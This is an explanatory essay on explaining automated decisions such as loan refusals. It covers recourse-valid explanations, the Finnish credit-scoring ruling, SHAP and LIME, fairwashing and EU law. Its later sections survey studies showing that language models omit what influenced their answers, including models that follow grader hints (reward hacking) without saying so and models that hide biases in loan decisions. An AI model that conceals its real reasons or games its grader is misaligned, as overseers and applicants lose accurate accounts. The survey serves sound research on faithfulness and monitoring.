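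Language models often give people in the baker's position a true reason that does not help them. In the preprint *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for requests denied under seven rule systems. Four of the systems controlled access to software, and three covered eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. The models did not make these decisions, so the study concerns how well they explain somebody else's rules.

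Because the rules were explicit, a program could calculate which changes would reverse each denial. Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing only the facts it cites could get the same request approved. In one case, a family had assets above the public housing limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. One model correctly cited the assets and the regulation, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the family would be denied again because of the home.

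Checking whether the reasons were true did not expose such failures. Arunkumar V measured how reliably a check ranked useful explanations above useless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When a denial had only one reason, checking that the explanation cited a true reason scored 0.93 for the smaller models. When a denial had several, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct (0.56 to 0.62). But the strongest judge scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, so the failure can be detected by asking about it directly.

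The most advanced models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. A one-sentence instruction to name every applicable rule raised the rate for every open model that had been below 90%. Even the advanced models did worse when a denial had four or more independent reasons. American credit notices rarely give more than four reasons, so an applicant with five independent obstacles could fix all four on her notice and still be denied.

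Some of these figures are too generous. The measure counts any change to the cited facts, even one the explanation never proposes, so an explanation that lists every changeable fact always passes. When three of the weaker models had to state exactly what the person should change, following their advice worked in only 17% to 21% of cases. The test cases were also artificial combinations of facts, so the study does not show how often real applicants receive useless advice. For some applicants, any advice would be useless because the obstacle is something they cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship.

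### The Finnish loan

The man in the Dutch authority's Finnish example would have got his loan if he had been a woman or had a different mother tongue, as in the right-hand column of the baker's table. He could not change these traits to get the loan, but he could use the information to contest the decision.

The man could not get it just by asking. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had tried to buy building materials online on credit in 2015. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, first told him that it did not need to justify its decision, and then that the decision was based on a statistical credit rating. He went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year.

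The ombudsman found that the lender gave applicants points according to the groups they belonged to. Members of groups with lower rates of payment default received more points, so women got more than men and Swedish speakers more than Finnish speakers. The man had no defaults on record, and the lender had not asked about his income. His score therefore came from his sex, age, language and place of residence. In 2018 a tribunal ruled that this was discrimination and prohibited it, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

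The explanation worked partly because the system was simple. It had a few inputs and a table of points, so an investigator could change "male" to "female", add up the points again and compare the total with the threshold. The meaning of the result was obvious because the inputs were categories that everyone understands and that discrimination law covers. The investigator was also someone other than the lender. An ombudsman could run a similar test on the roofer's application by submitting it with better prose, but she would first have to suspect that the prose affected the decision.

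The effect on other lenders is less clear. In a statement published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman said other creditors used similar scoring. Years later, *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported that some lenders had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

### Tools that disagree

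SHAP and LIME can give different answers about the same decision, and so can two runs of the same tool. In the baker's case, if LIME gives all four combinations of facts equal weight, each fact scores a half, as it does with SHAP. But a user can also set LIME to concentrate on combinations very close to the baker's own. LIME then gives almost all the weight to the combinations in which she has one or both problems, and the lender refuses her in all of these. Both scores fall to nearly zero, as if neither fact had mattered.

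Both settings are valid. The narrow one correctly shows that small changes would not help her, while the broad one accounts for what would happen if both problems disappeared. But a baker who received only the scores could not tell whether they described small changes or the removal of both problems. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's usual settings as rules of thumb and show that these settings can produce scores that do not add up to the model's output.

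LIME's explanation also depends on which variants it happens to sample. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Switching to another tool may not solve the problem. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) argues that every explanation method can fail in several ways and that none is clearly better than the others.

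In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, for reasonably flexible models, a family of scoring methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a change in a feature. Suppose a model favours higher incomes up to £60,000 but penalises anything above that. An applicant who earns £58,000 gets a large positive score for income because he earns well above the average, yet a rise of £3,000 would count against him. The score compares him with the average applicant, so it reveals little about how the model treats incomes just above his own.

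The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP values follow directly from the points and are much safer to interpret. For complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question, such as whether a higher income would help, and running the model repeatedly to answer it.

### Who chooses the explanation

A lender that explains its own refusal chooses the tool, the settings and the applicants used for comparison. If it sends a counterfactual, it also chooses which one. It could tell the roofer that it would have approved him if he had had no debts, and not mention his prose. The statement would be true and sound responsible, and an auditor who checked it by running the model would find nothing wrong with it.

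*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom to choose an explanation defeats the purpose of explanations when the giver and the receiver have opposing interests. There is usually no agreed correct explanation to check against, so the lender can pick the one that suits it without saying anything demonstrably false. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a related danger, in which an organisation presents a simplified account that matches most of its model's decisions but makes the model look fairer than it is.

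Svea Ekonomi's public statements show how much room a company has in explaining its decisions, even with a simple points system. After a customer took place of residence to be the deciding reason, the company told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that it had expressed itself badly. It said that residence was only one component of the score and that decisions rested on an individual overall assessment. The first claim was correct, but in the case that reached the tribunal, the company had not looked into the applicant's income or finances, so it had little individual information to assess.

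The same tools are more trustworthy when the person using them wants to find the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues had no reason to protect a program that relied on message headers. A regulator who could run the lender's model herself would be in a similar position, because she could choose the questions and test the roofer's application with any statement.

### Whether the tools satisfy European law

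Recent studies give companies little assurance that running one of these tools fulfils a legal duty. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to consider a bank's automated credit decision under the GDPR, using SHAP scores and contrastive explanations (similar cases with a different outcome). The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied. With nine questionnaires and six interviews, the study is better evidence of the kinds of objection lawyers raise than of how common those objections are. The Dutch authority's draft guidance also treats the output of such tools as incomplete.

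In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) examined a system under the AI Act that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They think explanation tools can help meet the act's requirements for transparency and human oversight but can't fulfil all of its obligations, some of which require risk management and legal assessment. The act mostly regulates the companies that build and use systems, so a tool that satisfies it may still do little for the patient.

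Chung and colleagues worry that explanation duties will become a box-ticking exercise, in which a company produces a chart of feature scores because the law seems to require one. The experts in the 2025 study judged whether an explanation conformed to the GDPR largely by whether it let people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. A chart that gave the roofer's statement 22 points would at least show him what to contest. If the lender sent him the counterfactual about his debts instead, he would probably start paying them off.

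## How often do language models leave out what influenced their answers?

The lender's model writes reasons for its decisions. If those reasons included whatever influenced each decision, reading them would be much easier than rerunning the model on thousands of altered applications. We can't tell from the roofer's letter whether they do, because we would first have to know what decided his case. Researchers avoid this problem by adding an influence of their own to a question, so they know what the model's reasoning should mention.

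### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks the question again with a hint favouring a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model does not switch to C, she discards the question. If it does, she assumes the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

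Suppose she does this with 1,000 questions and 200 answers move to the hinted option. The reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, so the model acknowledged the influence 25% of the time and left it out 75% of the time. If $a$ is the answer without the hint, $a'$ the answer with it and $h$ the hinted option, the definition in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) amounts to

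$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{cases where } a\neq h,\ a'=h \text{ and the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{cases where } a\neq h \text{ and } a'=h}.$$

Some of the 200 answers might have moved without the hint. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model that gives B and C similar probabilities can answer B one time and C the next. To correct for this, the researcher can repeat every question without a hint and count how many answers move to the option the hint would have favoured. If 20 do, the hint probably caused only about 180 of the 200 moves. The reasoning for the other 20 should not be expected to mention the hint, so the corrected rate is 50 out of 180, or 28%. If the model's answers varied more and 100 moved by chance, the rate would be 50%.

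Many researchers avoid most of this problem by making the software always choose the most probable token, so that the same question should get the same answer. But when two answers are almost equally probable, adding any sentence might change which one the model gives, whatever the sentence says. A stricter control would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompt. Sometimes the right answers in the worked examples appeared in a patterned position, and sometimes the prompt attributed an answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

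Turpin and colleagues also used questions about social stereotypes, where the people described in the question influenced the answer. Veldanda (2026) reports in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* that the explanations frequently justified stereotype-driven answers without mentioning the feature that triggered the stereotype. This is closer to regulators' concerns than a pattern in the position of correct answers.

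Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so the omissions were not due to a lack of room. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off.

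### Twelve open models

Two models are a small sample. In *Lie to Me*, Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, from nine model families. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each favouring a wrong answer. He then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. The main results cover five kinds of hint, because the sixth, a reordering of the options, added no text that a model could cite.

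| Hint | What the added text claims | Answers that moved | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
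| Unethical | This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that influenced their answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. The models most often left out social pressure, such as a professor's opinion or their own supposed earlier answer. Young had instead expected the grader hints to be among the least acknowledged.

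These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young's hints were more explicit, which could have made them easier to mention, and he suggests that the judging criteria and the version of the model may also have differed. Neither number can safely be treated as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

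A model with a high acknowledgment rate can also leave many influences unacknowledged, because the rate doesn't measure how often hints change its answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that changed its answers, far more than Seed-1.6-Flash. But hints changed 1,308 of Qwen's answers and only 612 of Seed's, so Qwen left the hint unacknowledged in about 415 answers and Seed in about 370. A lender that chose Qwen for its higher acknowledgment rate would get slightly more decisions with an unacknowledged influence.

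### When the missing factor is the reward

The grader hint matters more here than the professor hint, because a model that follows it gives the answer that will score well instead of the one its own reasoning supports. This is reward hacking, and an explanation that leaves out the hint conceals what the model is optimising for.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. This training made the model use hints more, but Young reports that its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Šekrst (2026) points out in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that the omissions appeared even without training against a monitor, which would have penalised the model for revealing what it was doing.

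The figure of less than 2% from Chen and colleagues is far below the 77.7% that Young found for grader hints. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Young gave finished models a plain English sentence about what the grader expected, which was an easy thing for them to comment on. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model had been rewarded for using hints, so it had learned to rely on them.

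The lender's model is more like the second case, because its preference for fluent writers came from training rather than from a sentence in the application. If the result also holds for lending, the letters would hardly ever mention that preference, but one experiment with planted hints is weak evidence about lending.

A study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers (2025) supports the same conclusion. Young reports that, on 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Most hint tests use misleading hints because, when a model switches to a wrong answer, it is easy to attribute the change to the hint. But a factor that a model learned in training will usually have helped its score, so these tests may overstate how often a model would mention such a factor.

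### What the applicant gets to read

Reasoning models produce a thinking text and then a final answer. An applicant would normally see only something like the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hints in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. Such words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

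The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in its thinking text 93% of the time but in none of its 819 final answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its final answer in 19.6% of cases. Across all models, when an answer followed a grader hint, the model mentioned the hint only in its thinking text 56.2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt's wording could also explain it. The models were told to select exactly one answer and were not asked for a justification, so a short reply that didn't mention the hint was reasonable. A model might include more in a refusal letter, which is supposed to give reasons.

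The word search also counted words that turn up in ordinary reasoning, such as "consistent" for consistency hints and "evaluation" for grader hints. Thinking texts run to thousands of tokens, so these words have many chances to appear. In *Lie to Me*, a similar search found acknowledgments in 99.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's thinking texts, whereas Claude accepted only 68.3%. The true gap between thinking and answers could therefore be smaller than 55 points. Even so, a regulator who asked the lender for the thinking text would probably learn more than the roofer could from his letter.

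### Asking the model to report its influences

The lender could try to get fuller reasons by telling the model to disclose everything that affected it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this in over 9,000 trials with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure is lower than Young's, but it covers every trial with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint and had less reason to mention it.

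Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference to how often they reported hints (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment, and to between 85% and 90% with a wider range of hints. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints, 68.2% of the responses still counted as reporting one. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow misleading hints more often.

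The 68.2% figure may be too high. Mehta detected acknowledgments by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which would also count a response saying that it had found no hints. Still, a lender that ordered its model to list every influence would have to expect some invented ones. The roofer might then be told that his postcode had counted against him when it had not.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them. They said they had noticed one in 99.4% of cases, and Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion is too strong, because the question is leading and a model can register a hint without following it. In the lender's case, a yes to such a question would show little about what had determined the decision.

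### What counts as a mention

All these rates depend on how acknowledgments are counted. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from his 12 models. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also checked the cases where the search had found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone on all the cases, found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

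The methods' results differed most in cases where a professor favoured an answer. The phrase search with the panel counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledgments, and Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases the panel method found an acknowledgment where Claude did not, while the reverse happened twice. A model might begin its chain of thought by noting that the professor favours C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then reach C by a shaky argument. A phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge looking for an answer that depends on the professor does not.

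The choice of method can change which model looks most open about what influenced its answers. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgments. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of six places among 12 models.

The stricter standard seems right for a refusal letter. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and a letter that mentioned the roofer's statement of purpose in passing but gave his debts as the reason would not meet that requirement.

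Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that omitting the hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete, because a short text cannot record everything in a large computation. They ran the test on three small models and found, as others had, that the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer.

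The researchers then replaced the whole chain of thought in those same cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the reasoning that had failed the hint test still affected the answers. They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints in tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of the hint being mentioned.

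Zaman and Srivastava treat the rising numbers as a sign of compression, meaning that the model could have mentioned the professor and often ran out of room or picked something else. This may well be true, but the roofer receives only one letter. If each letter had a 13% chance of mentioning his prose, the chance that at least one of 16 letters would mention it is

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx 0.89.$$

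So with a result close to 90%, 87 applicants in 100 could still get a letter that leaves out the decisive factor. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include the critical causes, so by their definition the letter is unfaithful even if its only fault is that omission. The objection is stronger for someone who can read many samples of a model's reasoning.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

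The hint test doesn't show whether models omit influences that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers instead. They asked 15 models pairs of questions for which exactly one answer should be yes, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X.

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it ignored the hemispheres, argued that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of each other, and wrongly answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, the model answered "no" 198 times to the first and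 126 times to the second. Each chain of thought looks plausible by itself, and neither mentions that something favoured "no", which is apparent only when the two are compared.

To exclude ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no, and its errors had to go in the same direction. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met these conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. To check whether these results were due to chance, the researchers collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

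Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus left out 75% of the hints that changed its answers in one study and almost never contradicted itself in the other. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas the other study counted all pairs, most of which probably involved no strong pull towards yes or no. A low rate of contradiction also doesn't rule out influences that favour the same answer however the question is worded.

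Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the models chose an answer first and then justified it. Reordering the question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model could then honestly reach a different answer. They doubt that this explains everything, partly because models sometimes changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in just the way needed to keep the same answer.

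### Loans and jobs

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested loan decisions, which are much closer to the roofer's case. The researchers used a language model to generate factors that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion or how formally she writes, and to produce two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor. They gave both versions to the model under test and checked whether its reasoning cited the factor when the decision changed. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications.

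Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone, and their reasoning mostly did not mention the tone. Signs of good English raised approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. The invented lender's preference for fluent writers is much stronger but of the same kind, and these models showed it without anyone using a lender's records to train it into them.

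Protected traits had effects of similar size. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and five did so in hiring, by roughly 3 to 5 points, usually without citing sex as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others. For one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, it gave explanations that would each look normal in a letter. It rejected one application, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

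This design handles chance better than the ordinary hint test. Random changes should flip about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the imbalance was too large to be due to chance. For religion, a difference of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications means about 92 more flips in favour of minority applicants than against them.

The mention rate is less reliable because it covers all the flips, including any that were noise. Religion appeared in Claude's reasoning for 12.4% of them. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips, so roughly 44 included a mention. If most of the others were noise, religion may have decided only about 92 cases, and a model that mentioned it in every one of those would have had a rate of 26%. The researchers classed a factor as unmentioned if its rate was below 30%, so even that model could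 have met the criterion. But on this estimate, the 44 mentions could cover fewer than half of the 92 cases, so Claude's reasoning left out religion in at least half of the decisions that religion changed.

The applications were synthetic and some variations may have changed more than the intended factor, so the direction of these preferences is less certain than their existence. To test their method, the researchers told a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret preferences and never classified an open one as secret.

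Searching the reasoning for prejudiced language would be a poor substitute for such comparisons. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the thinking steps was not highly correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

A model can also mention a factor without disclosing that it influenced the answer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions its reasoning sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a remark as a mention, so a model could be influenced by an applicant's religion, write that religion was irrelevant, and still pass their test.

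## Why can a model's stated reasoning differ from its computation?

Comparing matched applications can show that an applicant's religion changed a decision and that the stated reasoning left it out, but not how a model comes to write one thing while computing another. Researchers have studied this by tracing computations inside networks and interrupting models partway through their reasoning. They have found several mechanisms, and more than one could have shaped the roofer's letter.

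### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it says it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation and found a different method, which used two parallel paths and didn't carry a 1. One path estimated the sum as about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

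Claude's reply is a correct justification, like the one in the Dutch authority's square root example, but here there is also evidence of what the model did instead.

That evidence comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of one run through a more readable stand-in for part of the network. Lindsey and colleagues trained the stand-in because the network's own units each take part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of the active ones would mean little to a person. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls the stand-in a replacement model. It has 30 million components, but only a few are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The graph shows which components were active, how they affected each other, and which made the model's next word more likely.

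The stand-in copies the original imperfectly, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model. The graph also takes as given how the model moved information from one word to another, without explaining why. Researchers test a graph by altering the real model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is much better evidence that it used the path through Texas than the graph alone.

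Even so, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The addition example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so a graph of the lender's model that showed no problem would be weak reassurance.

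They found that the model used several paths for almost every prompt they examined. In the roofer's case, one path might run from his debts to "refuse" and a much stronger one from his awkward sentences to the same word. Neither path has to pass through the written reasoning, and a letter that described only the weaker one would still be coherent.

### Answers that come before the reasons

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the prompt suggested an answer and the model worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Barez and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer is 4. The model's derivation included a cosine of 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and ended at 4. The model had derived the cosine from the hinted answer, though a reader would assume it had found the cosine first. Lindsey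 and colleagues suggest that the model does this when a question is too hard to answer properly.

Writing towards a known ending is often useful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit". The same ability is less desirable in a refusal letter, where a model could write reasons to fit a decision instead of giving the reasons that led to it.

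A model can settle on an answer before its stated reasoning shows it, even when nobody has planted a hint. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the answer from the model's activations, they made the model answer immediately, and they showed the text so far to a different language model, which could respond that the text did not yet indicate an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other language model can, the text is lagging behind the computation.

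On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the outside reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose, which gives a result close to 0 if the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and about half that, 0.227, on GPQA-Diamond.

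On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2 until the 38th step, when the model noted in its reasoning that the question specified Python 3. The probe's prediction and the text then changed at about the same time.

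Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative. The term may be too harsh, because an answer that a probe can read isn't necessarily final. A loan officer who expects to refuse an application after a glance may still read the file with an open mind. But on the recall questions, stopping as soon as the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's performance and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of what the model wrote after that point made little difference to the result.

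Backtracking and sudden realisations seem to be better evidence of a model's computation. DeepSeek-R1 produced them about twice as often per step in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout as in those where it was (0.045 against 0.020). But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" in the text doesn't necessarily mark the moment when the model's answer shifted.

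Deciding on a short loan form may be more like answering a recall question than solving a graduate chemistry problem. If so, researchers could read the refusal in the model's activations before the model writes anything about the roofer's debts.

### What training rewards

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 accurately describes how people add at school. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through whatever changes to its network produced right answers. This training did not require the model's explanation to match the method it uses to add.

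Later training doesn't close this gap by itself. In the notation used earlier, a developer scores a response with a reward $R(x,t,y)$, which depends on the application, the written reasoning and the decision, but not on the activations. Suppose two models write identical letters and make identical decisions on every application in the training set, but one relies on debts and the other on prose, which were correlated in that set. Both receive the same reward, so training does not favour the model whose letters are true. If the people who rate the letters like reasons that sound responsible, training will favour such reasons in both models.

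Boppana and colleagues think that rewarding only correct answers explains much of what they found, even though it doesn't directly reward persuasion. Relevant and mostly true reasoning tends to help a model reach the correct answer, so the reward encourages it. But the reward does little to encourage brevity or an early indication that the answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues add that DeepSeek-R1's actual reward was more complicated.

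A developer could also try to reward faithfulness. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations in training with only partial success, and that models often went back to plausible but false reasons on complex problems. The lender could similarly submit each application twice, once in rough prose and once in polished prose, and penalise any letter that doesn't mention the prose when the decision changes. This might well help the roofer, but the training would cover only the factors the lender had thought to test.

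### Which steps matter

Even when the written reasoning affects the decision, a reader may misjudge which parts matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. In one step the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and in a later step that it might have put point A in the wrong place. Although the two sentences look equally important, only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

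They measured this by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of step $t$ is then

$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including step } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before step } t),$$

which is about 0.42 for the step about point A. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. For the smallest model they tested, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

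They then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. The best of the untrained judges beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in responses with a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with a correct one. Part of the difference may be that wrong answers often appeared in the last step with nothing leading up to them, which is easy to spot.

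The judges were language models, so the study doesn't show that a human expert would do as badly. It also covers mostly small models solving maths problems. A necessary step can also score zero. If a model is certain to work out a sum correctly, writing the sum down does not raise its chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. A regulator who used this measure on the lender's model would learn where the outcome was still open, but not necessarily the reasons for it.

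The measure does, however, show how hints affect a model's reasoning. Du and colleagues gave one small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people blamed the writer, and asked it who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not to blame, the figure fell to 15%. The hint had mostly settled the verdict before the reasoning began, so the reasons the model then wrote had almost no effect on it.

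### The case against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues use many of these findings in a broader argument. They start by observing that people already treat chains of thought as explanations. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, and 244 presented it as a way to make a system interpretable. The share was higher in medicine, at 16 of 42.

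Their next premise is that an explanation people rely on must be faithful, meaning sound, causally relevant and complete. They then argue that chains of thought often don't meet this standard. Besides the hint experiments, they cite models that correct mistakes without saying so. For instance, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length of 13 in the next step. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have used something outside them. Other studies found that models can solve more problems when they produce meaningless filler such as rows of dots. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation and not from the meaning of the words.

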